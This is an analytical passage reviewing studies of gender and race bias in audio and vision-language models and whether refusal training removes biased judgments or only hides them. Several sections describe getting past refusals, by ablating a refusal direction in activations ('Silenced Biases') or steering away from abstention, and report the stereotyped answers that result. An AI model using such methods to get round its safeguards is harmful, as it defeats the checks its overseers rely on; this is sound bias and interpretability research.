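Speech reveals things about a speaker that a transcript leaves out. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,370 recordings, in which men and women with similar accents said the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, one stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. Some pairs were jobs in the same field, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and others were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional".

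For four of the models, the researchers ran a text version too. It gave the transcript after a typical male or female first name, as in "Mary says:". They measured bias with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (male-typed ÷ female-typed answers for men) / (male-typed ÷ female-typed answers for women)

A value of 1 means that the speaker's gender made no difference. The table gives the ratios, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

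| Model | Jobs, from voice | Jobs, from name | Adjectives, from voice | Adjectives, from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

A model would get a ratio of 1.88 if it chose the male-typed job for about 58% of the men and 42% of the women. Three of the models relied more on the voice than on the name. GPT-4o Audio relied much more on the name for jobs, and its two results for adjectives were too close to tell apart. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies bias, which was true on average but not for GPT-4o Audio's job choices.

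GPT-4o Audio was also the model that consistently declined when the researchers asked whether a speaker was male or female. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess a speaker's occupation, yet the model chose between "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and its narrow margin of error suggests that it answered nearly every time. So the refusal did not extend to a forced choice that required a similar inference.

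GPT-4o Audio's answers still depended slightly on the voice. It chose the female-typed job 45.0% of the time for the lowest-pitched eighth of recordings and 51.5% of the time for the highest-pitched eighth. Pitch was at least part of the cause. On adjectives, the share of female-typed answers was 7.5 percentage points higher for the highest voices than for the lowest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers electronically lowered the pitch of the highest voices. The model therefore responds to a feature of the voice that differs between men and women, even though it refuses to identify the speaker as a man or a woman.

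This looks like a weak example of a blocked route. The model's remaining lean in the voice channel is small, and it leans more when it reads a name. Refusal training might have reduced the voice lean from a level similar to Gemini's, or the model might never have had much of one.

The effect of a voice also depends on the question. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice knowledge questions read aloud in male and female voices and several accents. The speaker made little difference. For English questions with the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% whichever voice read them. Reversing the order of the options often had a larger effect.

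### The same speech with a different face

Channels can also interact. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) generated 960 clips of standard native English or Korean and played each to nine models, first alone and then with a Korean, White or Black face. The models rated how native the speech sounded, from 1 for a heavy accent to 4 for a native speaker. Each clip's sound stayed the same, so any change in its rating must have come from adding the picture.

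Gemini 2.5 Pro rated English speech 0.87 points lower on average, almost a whole category, when it was paired with a Korean face. A White or Black face barely changed the rating. Gemini 3 Flash rated the same speech 0.30 points lower with a Korean face and 0.26 points higher with a White or Black one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of Korean speech hardly changed with any face, so it wasn't simply giving lower ratings whenever the speaker's looks didn't fit the language.

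The models also scored the speakers on other traits from 0 to 100, and the same face could raise one score and lower another. For English speech, adding a White face raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating of professional expertise by 4.7 points but lowered its rating of warmth in service jobs by 12.7. A Korean face raised both, by 5.3 and 3.4 points. These figures are based on only four generated faces per racial group, so some of the differences may come from the particular faces used.

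Three of the nine models showed no change in their ratings of how native the speech sounded. This is weak evidence that they are fair, because a model that gives everyone the same rating would also show no change.

The accent result matters for refusals because Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently recognize the speech as native from audio alone, yet a picture overrode that correct judgment. An audio-only test would have missed the error, and so would a photo-only test, since a photograph has no accent to judge.

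### One underlying judgment or several

In the politeness study, Gemma 3 12B predicted "barely polite" more often for men than for women when the prompt gave the gender in words, but more often for women than for men when it showed a face. The term "underlying judgment" suggests a single opinion that a model could express through any channel. Changing the channel might make such an opinion stronger or weaker but shouldn't reverse it, so a single view of how men and women judge politeness can't easily account for both results.

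Pictures also contain cues that a label lacks. In the emotion study, the models attributed more anger to Black people with darker skin than to Black people with lighter skin, although the label "Black" covers both groups. They also attributed different emotions to Asian, Latin and White people whose skin tone fell in the same category. The models therefore seem to have associations with skin tone, other facial features and words for race, and these may overlap without being the same. Pitch could be a similar cue in voices.

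This complicates the first section's proposed test for a blocked route. If a model refuses to rank two people from their photographs but ranks them from a description, the two judgments may always have been separate. In that case, the text result can show whether the refusal training carried over to text, but not how it affected the judgment from photographs.

A refusal in one channel could also stop only the less harmful judgment. If typed labels shift a model's answers more than faces do, as in the two studies of ratings and emotions, a developer who adds refusals only for photographs leaves the stronger bias in place.

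### Perception, wording or uneven training

Models may differ by channel because they perceive a group less reliably in pictures or sound than in words. This would shrink a gap without any change in judgment. Suppose a model identifies race correctly from 77% of faces, the average in the emotion study, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three groups. Any gap between two groups then shrinks by a factor of

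0.77 − 0.23/3 ≈ 0.69

so a 10-point gap with labels would become about 7 points with faces.

The mistakes were probably more common for some races than others. Three of the models in the emotion study were also in the politeness study, where they recognised at most 32% of Latin faces, but at least 76% of Black faces and 90% of Asian ones. Misperception could therefore explain much of the narrowing in comparisons with Latin people, but less of it between Black and Asian people. When the prompt included both a face and a label stating the person's race, the model didn't have to recognise race from the face, yet the gaps were still smaller than with the label alone. The face seems to have reduced them in some other way, perhaps by leading the model to treat the person as an individual instead of a member of a category.

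Poor perception can't explain the result in *Melange* either. The models identified the relevant traits in 90% to 95% of cases, and a model that couldn't tell which person had which trait couldn't have chosen the stereotyped person so often.

Perception seems to matter more for voices. The models that identified speakers' gender most accurately tended to show the most bias, while Llama-Omni and Voxtral, which did no better or only slightly better than guessing, showed no significant bias. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Whose Voice, Whose Avatar?*, where models heard a video game teammate and chose a male or female character to represent them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the character that matched the voice 98% of the time, while most open models did so about half the time. If a model that matches only half the time shows no bias from voices, it may be because it isn't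 using the voice.

Explicit wording is another possible cause. The phrase "a Black man" states race directly, while a photograph shows it among many other details. In the voice study, a first name was probably a weaker cue than several seconds of speech, which could explain why it influenced three of the models less. Researchers could separate the effect of wording from that of the channel by printing "a Black man" on a blank picture, or by having a narrator read out "a woman says" before a transcript. The difference between labels and faces would come from the wording if the printed words had the same effect as typed ones, and from the channel if they had the same effect as a photograph.

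The remaining explanation is that safety training covers one channel better than another. Holtermann and colleagues favour a version of this, in which safeguards developed for text fail when the input is speech. This fits the Gemini models, but explaining GPT-4o Audio would require the reverse, with voice better protected than text. That is plausible, since OpenAI trained GPT-4o specifically on questions about speakers' voices. These experiments cannot confirm it, however, because they all tested finished models.

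A proper test needs both channels before and after the training. If "lean" is the gap between two groups among the answers a model gives, the effect specific to images is

(image lean before − image lean after) − (text lean before − text lean after)

Suppose a model's lean is 30 points in text and 20 in images. A developer then trains the model to refuse questions about photographs, after which the lean is still 30 points in text but only 5 in images. The effect specific to images is 15 points. Someone who tested only the finished model would see a 25-point gap between text and images and might attribute all of it to the training, although 10 points of it existed beforehand.

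## Image tasks that do not ask for a judgment of the person

If a refusal only blocks one way of eliciting a judgment, that judgment should still affect what a model does with a photograph when nobody asks for it. Many earlier benchmarks asked for the judgment directly. For example, *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed models two faces side by side and asked where "the thug" was. Some newer studies still use pictures of people but ask for something other than a judgment of them.

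### A photograph attached to an unrelated request

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* tested sixteen open models and GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each prompt began "I've attached my photo" and came with a face from a public collection labeled by gender and by seven racial groups. The user then asked for a story, an explanation or an exam answer. The story had to be about an imaginary person and include details such as the character's job, education and personality.

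As noted in the first section, a sample of these prompts drew no refusals. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the time on samples of 300 prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks, including *ModSCAN*, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of the time. The researchers counted any reply they could not use to compare groups as a refusal, including answers such as "unsure", so some of these "refusals" were reasonable answers to questions that can't be answered from a picture.

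### How much the stories differed by user

A separate language model, which had no information about the user, extracted each character's job and other traits. For each job, let p be the share of its appearances that were in stories for male users. The gender score for that job is

score = 100 × |2p − 1|

so 0 means an even split and 100 means that the job appeared for only one gender. The researchers averaged the scores over all jobs. The table sets these averages beside each model's mean refusal rate on the four earlier benchmarks.

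| Model | Mean refusal rate, earlier benchmarks | Gender score for jobs | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 25 | 63 to 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77% | 59 | 80 to 20 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 19 | 59 to 41 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69% | 42 | 71 to 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 35 | 68 to 32 |

A model's refusal rate did not reliably predict how much its stories depended on the user's gender. Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused slightly more often than GPT-5, but its characters' jobs depended far more on the user's gender. Across the twenty models, the score ranged from 19 for GPT-5 to 72 for InternVL3.5-14B. The differences often followed stereotypes, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female users.

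The scores probably overstate the bias, because they count any departure from an even split, including those due to chance. The researchers gave no baseline for chance, but if gender made no difference, a job that appeared in twenty stories would still score about 18 on average. The equivalent score for the seven racial groups would be about 25. GPT-5's job scores were 19 for gender and 25 for race, so much of its apparent bias could be noise. Qwen's score of 59 is harder to explain this way, unless most of its jobs appeared in only one or two stories. Chance also would not keep matching nurses with women.

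The other tasks showed much smaller differences. On exam questions, the score is the gap in accuracy between male and female users divided by the sum of the two accuracies. GPT-5 scored 0.5%, which would be a gap of about 0.9 percentage points at 90% accuracy. For explanations, a language model compared a version written for a man with one written for a woman and chose the more technical one. GPT-5's average split was about 52 to 48. The most uneven model, InternVL3-14B, averaged 57 to 43 and reached 64 to 36 in physics.

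A model's bias in one task was at best a weak predictor of its bias in another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. If each model had a general opinion of men and women that affected everything it wrote for them, the correlations should have been higher.

### Personalisation or a judgment of the user

A model that adapts its answer to the user may only be personalising it. The researchers reply that a face carries no information about what someone knows, so a model that adjusts an explanation by gender must be guessing ability from gender. This is convincing for the explanation task, because the prompt asked for an explanation "so that I can understand", which encourages an answer suited to what the user can follow. A simpler answer for women would then reflect something close to the judgments of intelligence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse. However, the gaps in this task were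 small.

The stories are harder to interpret, because the prompt told the model to state the character's gender and race. The researchers accept that a model may give a woman a female character, and they left the character's gender out of the scores. But the character's job can depend on the character's gender. Suppose that, whoever the user is, a model makes 10% of its male characters mechanics and 2% of its female ones. Suppose also that 90% of characters share the user's gender. The share of stories about a mechanic is then

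male users: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

female users: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

This gives mechanics a score of 53. The model has a stereotype about mechanics, but it made no judgment about the user beyond identifying their gender. The researchers could have separated the stereotype from a judgment of the user by comparing only stories whose characters had the same gender, or by specifying the character in the prompt.

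### Describing a photograph and filling in a form

For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of people in seven occupations, with equal numbers for each combination of gender, race and occupation. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about 99% to 100% of the time when asked multiple-choice questions about each person's income, education, politics and religion. All three complied when asked to describe the same photographs.

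The descriptions differed between groups, but mostly in words for visible things, such as "tie" and "beard" for men. Some differences seem to come from which photographs were in the collection. "Pasta" was typical of descriptions of White people in several models, and "dessert" of Asian people, presumably because of what the cooks in those photographs were making. Gemini used "doctor" more for men, which is more suspicious because the collection had as many female doctors as male ones. The tone varied little. GPT-4o's score for positive wording was 23.0 for Black people, 22.8 for White people and 21.4 for Middle Eastern people. These results don't show that the models had estimated anyone's income without stating it, because a model can mention a tie without inferring anything from it.

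In a second task, the models saw a picture of a personal information form with five of its twenty entries filled in at random and had to guess the other fifteen. They tended to pair Asian people with Buddhism, for example. Human raters considered most of the 370 strongest associations socially biased, including the inference that an athlete is Christian. Some of these associations may be due to chance, because Huang and colleagues kept entries that appeared on as few as two forms.

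The form contained no photograph of a person, so this task measured associations between written categories. A model might make those associations without applying them to a face. Indirect tasks can also trigger refusals. Llama 3.2 answered the direct questions about photographs but refused 94% of the forms.

### Changing only the face

The problem with the pasta affects any comparison between photographs of different people:

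observed gap = effect of the face + effect of clothes, setting and everything else

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tried to remove the second part by comparing versions of the same photograph. They took 48 pictures of people in six occupations and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. They told the editor to leave the clothes, pose and background alone. If a model's answer differs between two versions, the edited face is the likely cause. However, about 12% of the versions had a different facial expression from most of their set.

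This control can change the result considerably. Gemini's salary guesses for Middle Eastern people scored 25.8 on a measure of how far they departed from its overall pattern with the *VisBias* photographs, and 2.1 with the edited ones. But for guesses about Black people's education, the score rose from 2.5 to 4.9. The two collections also covered partly different occupations.

In most of these experiments, researchers openly asked for a judgment. In one task, a model received two versions of a photograph and chose who probably earned more, who was more educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The researchers instructed it to approximate how people in society might judge, so its answer may not be its own judgment.

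Models mostly complied. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the 6,480 comparisons in the run for which they give counts. Refusals accounted for 87.3% of the discards, or about 17% of all comparisons, and inconsistent answers for the rest. They discarded 35% of the comparisons for the question about asking for directions, which is the closest to "who is more dangerous?", compared with 13% for the income question and 9% for the education question.

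The remaining answers were often extremely one-sided. For an average pair of groups, GPT-5 chose the same group as the higher earner 92% of the time. When choosing whom to approach, it favored the same group 72% of the time. Models tended to choose White men as the higher earners and women as the people they would rather approach.

In another task, closer to an indirect test, the model played a hiring manager, read a short biography with one of the portraits attached, and recommended a salary. The prompt never mentioned the portrait. Llama 3.2's recommendations varied by the person's apparent race in all six occupations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in three. For GPT-5, Chen and colleagues ran eighteen tests for effects of race, gender or their combination within individual occupations. Only one was significant at the 5% level, about as many as would be expected by chance.

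GPT-5 was therefore very consistent in choosing which face belonged to the higher earner, but the face had little detectable effect on the salary it recommended. A judgment that a model states when asked does not necessarily affect its other decisions, and the same could be true of a judgment it refuses to state. The biographies may have reduced the face's influence, since they gave GPT-5 better evidence than a face did. The face may also have had an effect too small to detect. With all occupations combined, the test for race narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

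### Which visible features change the answer

Race and gender are only part of what a photograph shows. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, generated 500 artificial faces and changed one feature at a time, such as hair, glasses or clothing. They then asked six open models to choose between 25 pairs of descriptions, including "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". For each edit, they calculated

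shift = P(favourable answer | edited picture) − P(favourable answer | original picture)

Because the person stays the same, the subtraction removes the model's baseline response to that face. About fifteen features accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift. Clothing had the largest effects, but those edits also replaced a head-and-shoulders portrait with a full-body one, so part of the shift may come from the framing. Comparing two full-body pictures avoids this problem. For young adults, business clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 8.5 percentage points and worn clothes lowered it by 17.4, so the two full-body pictures differed by about 26 points.

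In the first section's example, person B had a shaved head and a tattooed neck. In this experiment, a facial tattoo lowered favourable answers by only 2 points for young adults and raised them by 7 for elderly people. Baldness raised them by about 1 point. These results don't show whether the models would consider B dangerous, because none of the 25 choices was about danger, and a large change in one choice could have little effect on the average. Appearance mattered most for choices about style and wealth, and hardly at all for those about honesty or loyalty.

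Kolli and colleagues also asked openly. To discourage refusals, they said in the prompt that there was no correct or preferred answer. They excluded any remaining refusals and did not report a compliance rate, so the answers they kept could be a biased sample.

### Linking the refused judgment to the indirect task

A better test would start with a model that has not yet had refusal training. Researchers would show it many pairs of photographs and record how often it named each person as the more dangerous. Call this d for a given photograph. They would then attach the same photographs to identical rental applications and record how low the model ranked each one, t. Within groups of people of similar apparent race, gender and age, they would fit

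t = a + b · d + error

where a can differ between groups. That stops differences between the groups, including any personalisation by race or gender, from producing the result. The slope b shows how closely the rankings follow the stated judgment.

The researchers would next train the model to refuse the question about danger and repeat the rankings, using the values of d from before the training. If the training had only stopped the model from answering the question, b should stay about the same. If it had weakened the disposition, b should shrink. The researchers would also train a second copy of the model to refuse something unrelated, to measure how much any further training changes the rankings.

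None of the studies covered here tested whether a judgment that a model refuses to give about a person in an image still affects its other image tasks. In Huang and colleagues' study, models refused questions about photographs and then described the same photographs, but the researchers did not check whether the descriptions reflected the withheld judgments. The study with stories and explanations measured refusals on other benchmarks' prompts and never obtained the refused judgments. Chen and colleagues used the same faces for open questions and salary recommendations, but they tested finished models, which mostly answered the open questions.

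Researchers could strengthen the test by editing one feature at a time. For example, they could add a tattoo to a photograph and see whether the model calls the person dangerous more often and also ranks the application lower. The ranking might still fall for a separate reason, such as the model associating tattoos with missed rent. To find out whether the judgment of danger itself affects the ranking, researchers would have to change that judgment inside the network and see whether the ranking changes too.

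## What the network represents while the model declines

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations while it refuses, then alter them and see whether the answer changes. This lets them look for a withheld judgment without getting the model to state it. The three main experiments concern questions about objects in pictures, guesses about the gender of people whose faces are hidden, and stereotypes in text. None of them involved a refusal trained for photographs of people, so they provide only indirect evidence about such refusals.

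### Information present and information used

As the first section explained, a probe that detects a neck tattoo from a network's activations doesn't show that the network has judged anyone dangerous, because the tattoo may not affect anything the network does with the photograph.

The usual probe is a linear one, which computes

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. A score above zero means "tattoo". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, that high accuracy proves little, because the later layers may never use what the probe found, or the probe may rely on something that tends to accompany the tattoo, such as a collarless shirt. A very flexible probe can even learn from noise. To check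 for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy, so 95% accuracy on tattoos is very weak evidence if the probe also gets 90% on random labels. Low accuracy is inconclusive too, since the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

Experiments on text models suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), an internal measure of a person's expertise varied with the person's race and gender, but the reading level of the models' answers mostly did not. Both varied with socioeconomic status. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed selected internal features from Gemma 2 models. One removal reduced a measure of occupational bias by 6% and slightly improved accuracy on a task about names, so recognising a group and stereotyping it seem to depend partly on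 different features. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), a probe on Mistral 7B came 21% to 31% closer to real survey results for demographic groups than the model's own answers did.

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by removing it from the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. But the behaviour may stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change because the removal also disturbed other features. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful intervention as evidence that the altered activations influence the behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the behaviour arises.

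No photograph comes with a correct answer about danger, so a researcher would have to train a probe for it on the model's own judgments from before its refusal training, then apply it to the model that refuses. But a network's internal coding shifts during training, and a probe fitted to one version usually works less well on a later one. According to the first section's table, we should see a fainter trace if training weakened the disposition, but this shift could produce one by itself. A second probe for something the training did not target, such as glasses, would help check for this. If its signal fades as much as the danger probe's, the fading is not evidence of a change specific to danger.

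### A cautious instruction and three benchmarks

Gupta and Chakraborty studied how a vision-language model represents an image internally when it declines to answer a question about it. They took 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks (VQA-v2, GQA and POPE), which ask about objects, attributes and relations in ordinary pictures, and gave them to Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision. Each model answered once under a plain instruction and once under a cautious one that told it to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible and otherwise to say it could not determine the answer.

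The entries in their table of abstention rates are proportions, although the heading has a percent sign. Qwen3-VL's 0.32 on VQA-v2 means that it abstained on 32% of the questions, since a later table lists the same 0.32 beside 0.63 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones, and the three add up to 1. Under the plain instruction, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA never abstained, and Phi-3-Vision did so 4% to 7% of the time. The cautious instruction raised the rates to between 28% and 56% for Qwen3-VL, 36% and 44% for Phi-3-Vision, and 3% and 13% for LLaVA.

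To see whether an abstaining model still draws on the picture, the researchers blurred each picture heavily and measured the effect on the first token of the reply. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. At each layer they computed

V = (logit with the clean image) − (logit with the blurred image)

If the token scores 14 with the clean image and 11 with the blurred one, V is 3, meaning the detail in the image raised the score by 3. In all three models the image still influenced the first token when the model abstained, and Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the visual evidence survives. However, two of their chart captions describe the influence as weaker in the deeper layers when Qwen3-VL and LLaVA abstain, while the main text mentions only moderate changes there.

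### Whose first token the score follows

When a model answers "red", the first token is "red" or part of it, and V measures how much the picture supports that answer. When the model abstains, the first token belongs to the refusal. The instruction supplied a sentence beginning with "I", so in many abstentions V presumably measures how much the picture affects the model's tendency to start with that word. The picture could affect this tendency even if the model holds no answer about the colour of the bus, for instance because a cluttered scene makes the model more cautious.

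A more informative score would follow the word that the model gave under the plain instruction:

V(answer) = (logit of "red" with the clean image) − (logit of "red" with the blurred image)

The researchers would compute V(answer) as the model began to refuse. If it stayed high, the picture would still be supporting the answer the model was about to withhold.

The same problem affects their evidence about uncertainty. They found that the network's confidence in its next token was about the same when it abstained as when it answered, and inferred that simple uncertainty can't explain the abstentions. But a network that is uncertain what colour the bus is can, for that reason, assign a high probability to starting its reply with "I".

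The other limitation is that an instruction in the prompt produced these abstentions. Refusal training changes the weights, so it could have effects that an instruction can't. The reason for declining differs too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that language models' activations have separate directions for refusing because the model doesn't know and refusing because the request is unsafe. Strengthening either direction generally produced more refusals, but the models gave different reasons. An instruction to abstain when the evidence is unclear probably has more in common with the first kind of refusal, whereas "who is more dangerous?" can call for both.

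### Answers that came back after an intervention

Gupta and Chakraborty have better evidence from altering the activations. They estimated the direction along which abstentions differ from answers, then shifted the activations away from it without changing the picture or the cautious instruction. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply before and after the shift for the two models that abstained often.

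| Model and benchmark | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 32 → 9 | 63 → 81 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 28 → 5 | 53 → 63 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 56 → 1 | 41 → 68 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 44 → 33 | 34 → 39 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 40 → 30 | 33 → 45 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 36 → 10 | 55 → 85 | 9 → 5 |

When Qwen3-VL abstained less on VQA-v2, its right answers rose by 18 percentage points and its wrong answers by 5, so nearly four in five of the recovered answers were right. This is hard to explain unless the network still had the relevant visual information. Shifting activations also reduced abstention more in later layers than in early ones, and by the later layers the network has done much of its image processing.

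On POPE, however, Qwen3-VL's right answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by 30. (The figures after the intervention add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so the added answers were about as accurate as guessing. Before the intervention, the model was right on 93% of the questions it answered. It may have been abstaining mainly where it couldn't tell, as instructed, or the intervention may have spoiled answers it could have given. Its accuracy on the same questions under the plain instruction would help to decide between these explanations.

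After the intervention, Phi-3-Vision's abstentions on POPE fell by 26 points but its right answers rose by 30, because some wrong answers became right. Releasing withheld answers couldn't correct wrong ones, so the intervention must also have changed how the model answered. Even so, 85% right is far above guessing, and the model must have used the picture to get there.

The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that a model can decline while it still has usable information about what a picture shows. Developers often want this when a model refuses questions about people, as with Be My AI's descriptions of faces. None of these benchmarks tests whether the network also holds an opinion about the person.

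### Male guesses and female leanings

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) came closer to that in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated over 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or turned away, and a human checker discarded any that showed the person's gender. Four open models then described what each person was doing. Two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

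These neutral descriptions aren't refusals, because nobody had asked about gender. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows the range of answers across the four models and the leaning the researchers measured in the middle layers.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Forced guesses of "male" | Internal leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | male |
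| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | female |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | female |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% | female |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | female |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% | female |

The models guessed "male" for most hairdressers, although the models' activations leaned female. None of the 15 occupations showed the reverse, a male leaning with mostly female guesses.

### How the leaning score works, and how far to trust it

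The researchers call their measure the Latent Association Leaning Score. They start with two lists of words, one including "man" and "father" and the other "woman" and "mother". The method converts the activations for each patch of the picture into the same space as the model's representations of words and finds the 20 listed words closest to that patch. The patch's score is

score = (female words − male words) / 20

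A patch with 14 female neighbours and 6 male ones scores 0.4. The picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

Several controls support the method. Ten pictures without people averaged almost exactly zero. When the researchers added a man or a woman to an empty kitchen, the patches showing that person leaned toward the matching gender. Randomly assigning the words to the two lists removed 98% of the signal. Using 10 or 50 neighbours instead of 20 changed the difference between the genders by less than 15%.

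They also trained an ordinary probe on 200 pictures in which the person's gender was visible. At an early layer, it was 97% accurate on such pictures. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimate that the person was female correlated with the leaning score at r = 0.52, so each measure accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies that the comparison covered only about thirty pictures, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.74.

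Because the face is hidden, neither measure can be right or wrong about the person's gender, so their agreement doesn't show that the network has estimated it. Both could be responding to clothes. Giving a construction worker a pink hat cut the male leaning by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female leaning compared with blue ones. A network that associates pink with women would produce these shifts whether or not it was estimating the person's gender.

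### Why a forced guess can hide the leaning

Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered the activations to test whether the leaning affects the model's guesses. At one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, they removed from the image patches the component that separates female from male words. Guesses of "female" fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the drop for librarians amounts to only two pictures, compared with seven for nurses. Adding a female component taken from pictures of visible women raised the rate of "female" guesses from about 22% to 100% across three occupations whose workers the model usually guessed were male. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

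Pushing the activations far enough towards "female" shows that the model can use such information. Removing the information already there is more telling because it shows that the model had been using some of it, so the female leaning for nurses was both present and used.

A simple model shows how it can be used and still lose. Suppose the guess depends on a general tendency to say "male" plus whatever the picture contributes:

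log-odds of "female" = default + contribution of the picture

Suppose the model's default log-odds of guessing "female" are −3. A florist's picture adds 1, so the log-odds are −2 and the model guesses "female" 12% of the time. A firefighter's picture subtracts 1, which lowers the rate to 2%. The model guesses "male" for almost everyone, although the two pictures push it in opposite directions. If a researcher removes the florist's contribution, the rate drops from 12% to 5%, so that contribution was affecting the guesses. Someone who saw only the guesses would probably conclude that the network represents florists and firefighters in much the same way.

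So if the letting agent's assistant is forced to say which applicant looks dangerous, its answer could come mostly from a default. Other uses of the photograph might not share that default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested one, a program that finds similar pictures by comparing activations directly. For pictures of florists and preschool teachers, 70% to 80% of the closest matches showed women, which fits the model's internal leaning better than its male guesses do. The researchers call this result preliminary because the reference pictures showed women in indoor service jobs and men doing physical work outdoors, so the search may have matched the settings rather than gender.

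### What training had to do with it

The female leaning usually peaked in the middle of the network and fell sharply towards the end, while the male leaning persisted. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as a late filter that suppresses the female signal, and say the models have learned not to express their bias.

They measured the same leanings in the base version of Qwen2-VL, before instruction tuning, and found the same rise and fall in a milder form. This is evidence against blaming safety training for the filter. Post-training seems to have strengthened a pattern the model already had. Few such before-and-after comparisons exist for images. However, this one covers a single model and concerns a leaning that no one had specifically trained the model to withhold.

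The drop in late layers may not cause the male guesses either. A model produces its answer from the last position in the prompt and reads the image patches as it runs through the layers, so what the patches hold after the final layer doesn't affect the answer. When the researchers added the female component in late layers instead of middle ones, the guesses didn't change. The model may have already read the relevant information from the patches by then, but activations are also larger in late layers, which makes the same addition a proportionally smaller change.

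### Group preferences after researchers reduced refusals

The models in both image experiments had no trained refusal to overcome. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested models that did have one, though only in text. They asked ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to choose which of ten groups was most likely to fit a role. The 4,800 questions combined 30 roles, such as "a promotable employee" and "an organized crime kingpin", with 16 kinds of group, including nationalities and religions, and ten wordings. They randomized the order of the groups.

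The researchers identified a pattern in each model's activations that accompanies refusals of harmful requests in general, then reduced it while the model responded to their questions. The share of questions answered rose from 20% to 100% for Llama 2 7B and from 13% to 94% for Qwen 14B. A question counted as answered if at least one of many attempts produced exactly one group, so these rates overstate how often a model would answer on a single try.

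The answers were often extremely lopsided. A model with no preference would choose each group 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose Muslims as the most likely terrorists 90% of the time and Black people as the most likely reoffenders 56% of the time. Llama 3 8B chose Russians as crime bosses 97% of the time. For most of the negative roles, Qwen 14B chose overweight people more often than any other group.

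Himelstein and colleagues picked several of these as striking examples, and not all of them were hidden before the intervention. Llama 3.1 8B had already answered 92% of the questions, and the two Qwen2.5 models about 86%, so these newer models had far fewer refusals to remove. The method also finds strong preferences where no stereotype seems to be involved. When asked which race a person who sleeps at night was most likely to be, Qwen2.5 7B chose White 83% of the time. It may treat White as the default person, or it may default to one answer whenever a question gives no relevant information. The benchmark includes such neutral roles because a lopsided answer about crime means more if the same model's answers about sleeping and drinking water are less lopsided.

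The results still favour the view that, in the models that had refused most, refusal blocked the expression of an existing judgment. Only scrambling the activations would produce errors, but probably not such familiar stereotypes. Extending the method to photographs would be easier if text and images shared a refusal mechanism, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found signs of that in three of five models.

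### Whether the intervention created the preferences

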